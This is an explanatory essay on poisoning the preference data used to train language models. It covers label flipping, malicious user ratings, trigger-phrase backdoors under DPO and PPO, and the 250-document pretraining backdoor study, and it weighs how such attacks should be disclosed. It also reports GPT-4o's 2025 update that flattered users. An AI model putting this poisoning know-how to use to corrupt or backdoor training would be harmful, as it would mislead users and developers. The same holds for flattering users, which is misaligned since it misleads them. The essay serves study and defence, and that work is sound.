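# Publishing attacks on reward learning and alignment data: who gains, and how to disclose them

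## Preference data, poisoning and the ways to disclose a weakness

Language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's opinions. Someone compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such choices to train the model to give answers that people like. In data poisoning, an attacker changes or adds training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have published several attacks that work through people's choices, including one that requires only an ordinary user's access to a chatbot. Publishing an attack can help developers repair the weakness, but it can also help other readers exploit it. Software security researchers have faced this problem for decades and have developed customs for handling it, but they developed those customs for faults in code, which differ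 from weaknesses in a model that learns from opinions.

### How choices become training data

Preference data record which of two answers a person preferred, or whether a person rated a single answer up or down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. Training uses only the question, the two answers and the choice.

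People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey. Developers therefore ask people to choose between answers. Comparisons are also often more reliable than scores out of ten, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning.

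Many of the choices come from paid annotators. In Lambert's account, the developer signs a contract with a data company, they agree on long written instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches. A small contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard these ratings and train only on which answer was preferred.

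Teams without that kind of money use public datasets. HelpSteer, from the chip company NVIDIA, contains human preferences. UltraFeedback contains a language model's ratings, and its users pair the highest-rated answer to each question with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Commercial data are much harder to inspect. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose makers had released all of its human preference data along with their methods for collecting it. A researcher whose attack works on UltraFeedback therefore has little evidence about whether it would work on a company's private data.

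Users are the remaining human source, and the most awkward one for poisoning because anyone can be a user. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers often rely on ratings from everyday users as well as paid annotators. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if a user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar clause about its thumbs buttons. Anthropic stores the rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback.

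The phrase "may train" does not specify how much a rating counts, and the public cases differ. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model whose developers trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. They used its predictions to help select training examples, but regarded using such signals in reinforcement learning as an unsolved research problem. OpenAI had gone further in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes combined to cause the problem and that the user ratings likely amplified it. The episode involved no attack, but it matters for poisoning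 because it is a documented case in which user ratings helped train a widely used model and probably affected its behaviour in a way the company's tests missed.

### From votes to scores

The usual way to train on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and uses the preference data to train a separate reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

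To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write R(x) and R(y) for the scores of two answers x and y to the same question. The probability that a person prefers y is then

Pr(y beats x) = exp(R(y)) / (exp(R(x)) + exp(R(y))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as y's score increases relative to the other answer's. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer.

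Suppose ten people compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. With a single pair, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share, 0.7. Solving the formula for the gap between the scores gives R(A) − R(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Now suppose a dishonest party reverses some of the seven votes for A.

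| Votes reversed | Result, A to B | Fitted gap R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 6 to 4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 5 to 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | −0.41 |

Three reversed votes are enough to make the reward model score B higher. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, three votes are 0.03%.

That percentage needs careful handling because the example isolates one comparison. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it can't rely on a separate tally for each pair. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues show how this works in a simplified version, where the score is a weighted sum of features of the question and answer. During training, every comparison in the dataset affects the same weights.

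Thousands of honest comparisons between similar answers can outweigh three dishonest ones. But if the dishonest comparisons do shift a weight, they change the score of every answer that has the corresponding feature, including answers to questions the attacker never saw. An attack on a real system might therefore need more or less than 0.03%, and the figure can only be found by experiment.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the score with the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write an answer than it was before DPO, multiplied by a constant, β, that controls how far the model may move. With β set to 1, the seven-to-three vote would multiply the model's odds of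 writing A rather than B by 7/3, again treating the pair in isolation. After three reversals the factor would be 4/6. With a smaller β, the same votes would move the odds further.

DPO is cheaper and simpler than full RLHF, and Lambert lists Meta's Llama 3 Instruct among the popular models trained with it or a variant. But DPO trains the language model directly on the preference data, including any poisoned records. Developers who use RLHF can test the separate reward model before using it to train the language model, and DPO doesn't give them that opportunity.

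Thumbs ratings fit neither scheme neatly, since a user usually rates one answer without seeing another. A developer can train a classifier on the ratings, as in *CharacterFlywheel*, or use a method that learns directly from them, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which Hilel and colleagues used in their experiments.

### Poisoned preferences

The vote example is label flipping, a form of poisoning that reverses recorded preferences but leaves the answers unchanged. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who uses this method to promote or demote chosen outcomes. The attacker can flip up to a fixed number of labels but cannot edit the answers. The limit reflects practical constraints, such as the price of bribing annotators or the difficulty of creating fake accounts.

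Other attackers add records of their own. An added vote has less effect than a reversed one, because it gives a vote to B without taking one from A. An attacker would need to add five votes to overturn a seven-to-three majority for A. But someone who adds records may also be able to influence what the answers say, which allows attacks that flipping votes does not.

Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase is present. The developer's tests will probably not contain the phrase, so the model can look normal until someone uses it. Wu and colleagues call these Trojan attacks and treat them as a separate kind of threat from the one they study. The attacker must get the phrase into both the training data and the finished model's input. Plain label flipping needs no phrase and affects anyone who asks a relevant question.

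Wu and colleagues point out that developers commonly collect preferences over the internet from strangers. An attacker can sign up for annotation work on a crowdsourcing site, get hired by an outsourcing firm, or pay existing annotators to vote as told.

Developers have some chance of catching false facts by reading the training data. If a document says that Jacob Zuma is the current president of South Africa, a checker can look up who the president is and delete the document. Preferences are harder to screen because a checker cannot look up the right answer. Wu and colleagues argue that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out poisoned preferences, since a strange choice may just reflect unusual taste.

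Suppose the person in the South African example had preferred the answer "Jacob Zuma". A reviewer could establish that the answer was wrong, but not that the vote was dishonest. The person may have been mistaken, or may have liked a short reply better than a paragraph with a caveat about checking sources. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a study of the feedback that users give during conversations, mentions that some people favour detailed explanations and others short answers. Lambert stresses that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

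In mathematics or programming, however, software can often check which answer is correct, which makes a reversed label stand out. Patterns across many records may also reveal an attacker when no single record does, for instance when one account always votes against everyone else, though honest people with minority tastes do that too. Removing users' identities from their ratings, as Anthropic does for privacy, makes such patterns harder to find unless the company looks for them first.

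### What a researcher can do with an attack

A researcher who has found a working attack has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much.

**Full disclosure** means publishing the weakness with its details at once, without first giving the developer time to act.

**Coordinated disclosure** means reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed or fixed delay, called the embargo. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) describe this as the well-established practice in software security, with about thirty years of history, and argue that it needs substantial changes to work for machine learning.

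**Publication without code or details** means reporting that the attack exists, what access it needs and how well it worked, while withholding anything that would let a reader repeat it, such as the code or the poisoned examples.

**No publication** means that the public never gets an account of the attack, although the researcher may still tell the developer in private.

Researchers can combine some of these methods, because an embargo determines when the public learns of a weakness and withholding determines how much it learns. For example, a research team can warn a company, wait three months, and then publish a paper without the code.

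Hardly anyone defends permanent silence as a general rule for research on preference data. The dispute is over whether to publish a working attack in full, withhold the details, or tell developers first. Supporters of each option want to prevent the most harm overall, weighing how much disclosure helps defenders against how much it helps attackers. They can still disagree because the best option depends on how much more attackers learn from the paper than they could have worked out alone, and on whether developers can use it to protect their models.

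## What published attacks on preference data have shown

The harm an attack paper can do depends partly on how many readers could carry out the attack. One published attack needs only a chatbot account. Others need a copy of the developer's preference data, and sometimes a model already trained on it, which few outsiders have. The reported success rates come from different tests, so a figure such as 65% or 100% means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as a success.

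### An attacker with a user's access

In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can write prompts and rate the model's answers but can't write or edit them, so the attacker can reinforce a falsehood only if the model states it at least sometimes.

The researchers first checked whether models would give the false answer. GPT-5 did so in 43% of cases, over five trials of 30 answers each. The rates were 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% for Zephyr-7B-beta, two open models with about 7 billion parameters. At GPT-5's rate, one person could collect 200 false answers in about 465 attempts, or nearly eight hours at one minute each.

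The researchers did not use GPT-5 after that. They trained the two smaller models to find out how the ratings affect a model. The main results come from Zephyr, a 2023 model.

The researchers invented an animal and built a training set of 2,000 examples. A simulated attacker supplied 200 of these, and the other 1,800 were ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback. They then had the model choose between a statement describing the animal as real and one denying that it existed. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. One version of the attack raised this to 51% and another to 65%. Another simulated attacker, who could write records directly into the training data, raised it to 97%.

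A model that picked at random would score 50% on this test, so at 51% the model had stopped rejecting the false statement but didn't yet prefer it. At 65% it had a mild preference. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general ability, stayed at around 60%, so a developer who watched only such benchmarks would have missed the change.

In the fake-news runs, the researchers planted false headlines about real companies and institutions, such as a sudden fall in the stock market. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 80.7%. (Hilel and colleagues give 86.7% for the final rate on their poster for the study.) The final rate makes the attack look stronger than the gain does, which was about 47 percentage points, close to the weaker of the two results for the invented animal. The researchers think the high baseline makes their result conservative, because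 the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. This seems doubtful, since a model that already accepts a falsehood a third of the time has less far to go than one that accepts it 5% of the time.

### What the model writes unprompted

Hilel and colleagues also asked the trained models open questions, because people rarely ask a chatbot to pick between two prepared statements. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers contained the planted claim.

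For the animal and the fake news, the attack mostly failed this test. The researchers tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples and poisoned 10%, 30% or 40% of them, and the model went back to its earlier answers. The largest attack used 2,000 malicious examples, which would take one person about two weeks of full-time work at the pace estimated for GPT-5. In a preliminary run, the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, a larger share of a company's training data than an ordinary user would supply, and the planted claim appeared in 16% of answers. The poster gives lower figures for large training sets, 11% for the animal and 8% for fake news.

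The attacker with direct access to the data did far better and got the planted claim into 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can evidently put a false fact into a model's free-form writing. The user-level attack does worse because its ratings come from unusual conversations, and the model mostly doesn't carry the claim over to a plain question.

Code was the exception. The researchers tried to make the model write programs that skip a security check when connecting to a financial website. With only 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, 60% of the programs it wrote in response to open requests had the flaw. In the two-option version, it chose the insecure program 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest that training can more easily strengthen something a model already knows how to do than overturn what it knows about the world. Of their results, this one should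 worry developers most, because the attack needed only a user's access and a modest number of ratings, and the test was realistic. But the researchers tested only one flaw in one kind of program, so the result doesn't establish that the attack would work for insecure code in general.

Most of these results come from training with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single ratings. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, adds a test with DPO, and Hilel and colleagues write in its abstract that the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization". That description is generous, because the effect was much weaker with DPO. With the same 2,000 examples, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of two-option answers and 5% of open ones, compared with 51% and 65% in the earlier results. The researchers call the two sets of results comparable. It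 is unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the starting rate, but it is far below the earlier result either way. The researchers matched the DPO settings to the earlier runs as closely as they could, and an attacker who tuned the attack to DPO might do better. On current evidence, a developer's choice of training method could determine whether the attack is worth attempting.

### From the simulation to a deployed chatbot

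In these training experiments, the researchers assembled the poisoned examples from prepared prompts and answers and used a program to attach the ratings, so no user pressed a thumbs button. They then mixed in the UltraFeedback data and trained on the result. Each run took less than an hour on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. A real attacker's ratings would have to get through several steps that the simulation leaves out.

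A malicious rating can have much effect on a model only if the company uses it and gives it much weight. The experiments turned every malicious rating into a training example. *CharacterFlywheel* used ratings only through a classifier, and for GPT-4o they were one reward signal among several. In both cases, a few hundred malicious ratings would reach the model only through a signal that the company built from everyone's feedback. They might still affect the model, but the experiments don't measure this.

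Scale is the other difference. One person can supply 200 ratings, or 10% of 2,000, but would need to supply 100,000 to reach the same share on a service with a million rated conversations. Hilel and colleagues reply that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, and they have some evidence. When they mixed 100 poisoned fake-news examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They explain that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so does little to cancel the attacker's.

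This explanation is plausible. The ordinary examples in the test were general-purpose data, but on a real service many people ask about the stock market, and their approval of accurate answers would count against the attacker. A little-known person or product would have no such protection, because hardly anyone else would be rating answers about it. If the researchers are right about numbers and shares, the attack is more dangerous for obscure subjects than for the headlines they chose. Even 10,000 examples is a small dataset by commercial standards.

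Some differences favour the attacker. A determined person could open many accounts and keep going for months. The researchers also found that Zephyr sometimes added text around the requested answer, while the stronger models didn't, so a better model might give the attacker cleaner material. The researchers say that commercial systems may have safeguards they can't evaluate. Their experiments show that ratings alone can change what a small model chooses and how it writes code, but it is unknown whether an ordinary user could do this to ChatGPT or Claude.

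### Choosing which labels to flip

A dishonest annotator can corrupt training more easily than a dishonest user, because the developer has already asked for the annotator's opinion and intends to train on it. Wu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can look through the comparisons and choose which ones to reverse. Their 2024 study used LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, so the results are dated, but the most striking number is still worth examining.

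In one study, researchers trained a reward model on about 30,000 pairs of answers labelled for harmlessness. By reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, they achieved 100% success both at pushing a target answer above the others and at pushing one below them. They chose the hardest targets, promoting the answer with the lowest score and demoting the one with the highest. Accuracy on ordinary test comparisons barely changed. They ran this language-model experiment only once because it required so much computing, but repeated each of their other experiments five times.

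An attack succeeded in that test if the reward model gave the wrong scores. Wu and colleagues then used poisoned reward models to train a language model and counted how often it gave a target answer, which this time they had picked at random. Without an attack, it gave that answer less than 1% of the time.

| Labels reversed | Language model gives the target answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 93.5% |
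| 5% | 99% |

The well-known 0.3% figure therefore applies to the reward model. The smallest share they report for a finished language model is 1%, or about 300 labels, which one annotator could still supply.

Wu and colleagues attribute the small number of labels needed to the dataset, which repeatedly compares a fairly limited set of answers, many of them identical. A few dozen reversed labels can then outweigh most of the honest labels about one answer, much as three did in the ten-vote example. Attacks on more varied data had to reverse a larger share of the labels, so 0.3% is the figure for the easiest case, not for reward models in general. In tests with simulated robots, reversing 10% of the labels gave about 90% success for one robot and just over 50% for two others. In Atari games, the best attack reached nearly 50% success with 5% reversed. On comparisons built from Amazon product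 reviews, reversing 1% gave 60–70% success and reversing 5% gave 100%.

The attack methods matter as much to the publication debate as the percentages. Wu and colleagues tried two kinds. Gradient-based attacks calculate how each label influences the finished model, which takes expertise and a lot of computing. One variant took around 12 hours to prepare a single attack on an Atari game. Simple heuristics rank the comparisons by a rough measure and flip the ones at the top. The gradient-based attacks did better on the simulated robots, although the two kinds performed similarly there when the attacker could flip only 1–5% of labels. They were about equal in Atari, and the heuristics were clearly better on the product reviews against a neural network.

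Wu and colleagues didn't run the gradient-based attacks on the language model because it was too large. The 100% result therefore shows what simple heuristics can do, with no sophisticated attack in that setting for comparison. They note that this simplicity makes the threat more serious, since the people who supply the preferences could use such methods themselves.

An attacker has to see the comparisons to rank them, and an annotator sees only the ones the company assigns. The researchers tested attackers who knew only part of the dataset and found that success fell fairly slowly as they knew less, but they report this only for the robots and the games. For language models, it is still unclear whether a lone annotator could mount the attack or whether it would take someone with the whole dataset.

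Theorists have also studied how few preferences an attacker needs to flip, which matters if each flip costs money. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to steer a model trained on a fixed dataset toward a chosen behaviour. The paper notes that this is harder than tampering with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an attacker can set the rewards to any number, because a flipped preference affects the trained model only indirectly and the attacker can't create new comparisons. Even so, a small, well-chosen set of flips can be enough, according to the summary in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The same summary cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds records may need a large number of them. This fits the ten-vote example, where an attacker needed to reverse fewer votes than they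 would have had to add. But the experiments behind the efficient attack used synthetic data and data built from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, so they don't show how much it would cost to attack a commercial model.

### Backdoors and the training method

Attackers who plant a backdoor often need less poisoned data, because the model has to learn only that a fixed phrase goes with bad behaviour. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests on many subjects. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They found that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, was enough with DPO. An attacker needs to poison at least 4% with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm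 commonly used in RLHF.

The figures that make DPO look eight times easier to poison than PPO come from different experiments. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from earlier work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, and they give it variously as 3–4%, at least 4% and 4–5%. They also carefully chose which comparisons to poison, and their results for Llama 2 show how much that choice mattered. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average ratings after five passes through the training data were as follows.

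| Data poisoned | Comparisons picked at random | Comparisons picked for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |

An attacker who picks comparisons at random also needs about 4% with DPO to match the harmfulness that careful selection achieves at 0.5%, so most of the eightfold difference comes from selection. DPO accounts for some of it, because selection helps there, whereas Rando and Tramèr found that picking comparisons with the largest gap in reward didn't make their attack on PPO more efficient. Training time also matters, since after two passes instead of five, the carefully selected 0.5% produced a rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random selection.

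This selection is out of reach for most attackers. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the clean data and then used it to find the most influential comparisons. These depended heavily on the model, so an outsider probably couldn't find them with an open model and apply the results to a company's private one. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's, and Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who also couldn't use a trigger phrase would need to poison a large share of the data. Without a trigger, flipping a carefully selected 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

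More recent experiments give qualified support to the view that PPO is harder to poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models (Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3) and picked their poisoned comparisons at random. They measured how often a harmful request containing the trigger phrase got a harmful answer. On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 2% of the preference data raised this rate to 100% with DPO, while poisoning even 5% had no meaningful effect with PPO.

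Sanderson and colleagues then also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes before preference training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They planted the backdoor in 2% of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests (about 90 of 4,500), and it then worked over 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, cut that rate to almost zero, so a developer who tested the model at that point would have thought the problem was solved.

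Poisoning a small share of the preference data restored the backdoor, so the problem wasn't solved. Under DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and at most 1% of the preference data gave nearly 100% success. Under PPO, poisoning both stages worked where poisoning either one alone had failed. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that studies of one stage at a time underestimate the danger. That inference is fair, but the combined attack is also harder to carry out, because it requires either one attacker with access to both datasets or two attackers whose poison happens to work together. Sanderson and colleagues leave out GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, and argue that it resists poisoned preferences.

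*PoisonBench* (2024) tested more than 20 models on the same eight scenarios, because results from a handful of models are weak evidence about others. In some scenarios the attacker tries to insert chosen content into a model's answers, and in others to weaken qualities such as helpfulness. Before that, researchers had mostly studied poisoned instructions rather than poisoned preferences, and they had no standard test for comparing models. The benchmark is useful for its breadth, but its models are now at least two years old.

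The company that runs the training can also be the attacker. Hilel and colleagues cite *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), by Erfan Entezami and Ali Naseh, as evidence that training with a reward model is vulnerable to this too. A hostile platform already has full access, so publishing the details of such an attack tells it little it couldn't work out itself.

Even the 2026 experiments by Sanderson and colleagues used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Neither they nor Hilel, Wu, Pathmanathan and their colleagues poisoned the training of a live product. The skill ratings in the table are estimates based on each study's access and methods.

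| Attack | Access | Data changed | Result | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilel and colleagues, invented animal | Write prompts, rate answers | 10% of 2,000 | Picks false statement 51% or 65% of the time, up from 5%; open answers mostly unaffected | Low |
| Hilel and colleagues, fake news | Same | 10% of 2,000 | Picks false headline 80.7% of the time, up from 34%; open answers mostly unaffected | Low |
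| Hilel and colleagues, insecure code | Same | 10% of 2,000 | Flaw in 60% of programs | Low |
| Hilel and colleagues, animal with DPO | Same | 10% of 2,000 | 11% in two-option test, 5% in open answers | Low |
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | See the comparisons, reverse chosen labels | 0.3% of about 30,000 | 100% success, single run | Moderate |
| Wu and colleagues, language model after RLHF | Same | 1% | Gives target answer 93% of the time | Moderate |
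| Pathmanathan and colleagues, backdoor with DPO | Edit prompts, reverse labels, use a model trained on the clean data | 0.5% of about 42,500 | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 on Llama 2 | High |
| Sanderson and colleagues, backdoor with DPO | Edit prompts and reverse labels | 2% | 100% success on the smallest model | Moderate |
| Sanderson and colleagues, backdoor with PPO | Same | 5% | No meaningful success | Moderate |
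| Sanderson and colleagues, two stages with DPO | Same, plus the fine-tuning data | 0.5% of refusal examples and up to 1% of preferences | Nearly 100% success | Moderate, but needs two datasets |

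## The case for publishing in full

People who favour publishing attacks in full think developers gain more than attackers do from reading about a weakness. The fullest argument for this view accompanies a 2025 study of pretraining data, the public text a language model learns from before anyone collects preferences about its answers. Only part of that argument applies to preference data.

### The 250-document study

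Anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later collect as training text. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of that text, which made large models look safer because they train on more of it. In one earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1%. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters would need 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 study.

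*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training models from scratch. Most of the team came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the amount of text that the rule of thumb recommends, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text, with the same numbers of poisoned documents. They ran each of these 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

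The documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the phrase. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

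Anthropic's announcement of the study describes the effect as nearly identical across model sizes, which is fair for the runs with 500 documents. With 250 documents, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. This gap is further evidence against the old assumption, because the smallest model had the highest share of poison and was affected least.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a low-stakes behaviour, because they could measure it on a freshly trained model, whereas researchers can often measure other backdoors, such as insecure code, only after further training. They don't know whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English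 to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

None of these experiments used preference data; the closest used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, to comply with harmful requests when a particular phrase was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. This fits Hilel and colleagues' claim that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, but the support is only indirect because a rating gives the model much less information than a complete answer does.

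### Why the researchers published

Souly and colleagues accept that their paper could make malicious people more likely to try poisoning. They think the benefits are larger, partly because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the dataset. The developer can also examine the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. News that an attack is practical should help the developer more, since the developer can still look for poisoned documents that the attacker can no longer change.

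Researchers who publish attacks in full also don't want them to surprise developers who thought them impossible. A developer who believed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data might have built the wrong defence. Suppose an attacker submits 155,000 poisoned documents and a filter catches 99% of them, leaving about 1,550. The attack fails if it needs all 155,000, but succeeds if it needs only 250.

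In its announcement, Anthropic gives a third reason, which Souly and colleagues leave out of their ethics statement. It argues that attackers already had trouble getting any of their own material into a developer's training data, and that this was a bigger problem for them than the exact number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could just make the page longer. On this view, knowing the number 250 is of little use to an attacker.

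This third reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement. Anthropic also writes that producing 250 documents is trivial compared with producing millions, and that this makes the weakness "far more accessible to potential attackers". If the number was never the obstacle, lowering it can't make the attack much more accessible. Both statements can be true only if the finding mainly persuades some attackers that poisoning a large model is worth trying, which is the risk that Souly and colleagues concede. The main experiments also didn't test the example of the long page, since they varied the number of documents and kept their length in the same range.

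The study also stopped short of full disclosure, because Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data. They argue that the paper is safe because they withheld these, because the attack was already in the literature, and because they never carried an attack through to a finished assistant. Anthropic helped run the study, so at least one developer knew about the result before the public did. But the paper explains how the team made the poisoned documents, and the attack is simple, so withholding the code probably wouldn't delay a competent attacker for long.

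UK AISI's own announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, justifies publication more briefly, as a way to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models. That is a reason to announce the result widely, but it doesn't settle how much technical detail the announcement should contain.

### Whether the reasons apply to ratings and comparisons

A malicious rating, like a malicious web page, reaches the developer before training starts, so the developer can inspect it. What an inspection can find depends on the attack. In Hilel and colleagues' attack, the user has to steer the model into stating a falsehood, which leaves a strange conversation on the developer's servers. Publication favours the defender in this case, because a developer that has read the paper knows what kind of conversation to search for.

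Label flipping leaves no such trace, because the attacker changes only the vote. Even text that an attacker adds can be hard to spot. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured answers praising or criticising a chosen target, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. The poisoned answers closely resembled genuine ones, and the researchers concluded that trying to detect them was ineffective. Acting after the attacker doesn't help a developer who can't tell poisoned data from genuine data.

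The order of moves also favours the defender less when training is ongoing. Hilel and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback. A user can submit ratings for one batch, check whether the next version of the model has learned the planted claim, and try something different in a later batch. Someone who poisons web pages can do this too, but probably has to wait longer, since developers don't pretrain a new model with every update.

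The argument about surprise applies to user ratings better than the other two do. Hilel and colleagues list three reasons why people had considered such ratings safe:

- Many users give feedback, so no single person should have much influence.
- Preference training was thought to affect tone and style more than what a model knows.
- Users can rate answers but can't write them.

Their experiments most clearly undermine the last belief, since simulated users changed what a model chose just by writing prompts and giving ratings. The first belief also looks weak, because the attack still worked when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples. The second is harder to settle, because a model that picks a false statement from two options may still not write it unprompted. A developer who held all three beliefs could learn from the paper which ones to give up, and would otherwise have had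 little reason to run the experiment.

However, a developer who has read that dishonest preferences can corrupt a reward model learns little from another demonstration on a slightly different model. Later papers need a better justification, such as a new type of attacker or evidence that a defence fails. Hilel and colleagues' work meets this test because, unlike earlier attackers, theirs couldn't write or edit the training records.

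Anthropic's point about access is weak for attacks that use ratings. Anyone with an account can rate answers, so an ordinary user already has some of the access that a web attacker struggles to get. The user is limited by how many ratings one person can produce and how much weight the company gives them. Attack papers report how many ratings an attack used. Someone who assumed that the attack needed a million ratings would have had no reason to start, but now knows that a few hundred changed a small model in a simulation. A low number is therefore useful information for a user, even if, as Anthropic says, it isn't for someone poisoning web pages.

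A malicious user can learn from Hilel and colleagues' paper that the method works in principle, but not whether a particular chatbot would learn anything from the user's ratings, because the company may already filter them out.

The argument about access is much stronger for paid annotators. An attacker first has to get the job or bribe someone who has it, and no paper makes that easier. After that, controlling enough labels is hardly a problem. Wu and colleagues mention an open safety dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs labelled by only 70 people, and calculate that four malicious annotators could poison nearly 6% of it. If the work were divided equally, each annotator would control about 1.4% of the labels. Wu and colleagues steered a language model by reversing just 1%, although their attacker could choose labels from the whole dataset, while an annotator can only change the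 ones they are assigned.

So the three reasons most strongly support publishing attacks by annotators, at least where the company has some way of catching them. They support publishing attacks that any user could try less strongly, even though those are the attacks developers most need to hear about.

### Secrecy and rediscovery

Supporters of full publication also argue that secrecy doesn't last. If one team can think of an attack, so can another, and the second team may not tell anyone. Developers who rely on attackers' ignorance are then unprotected without knowing it. The argument has some force for preference poisoning because the basic idea is simple. Anyone who knows that a company trains its model on votes can guess that dishonest votes might change the model.

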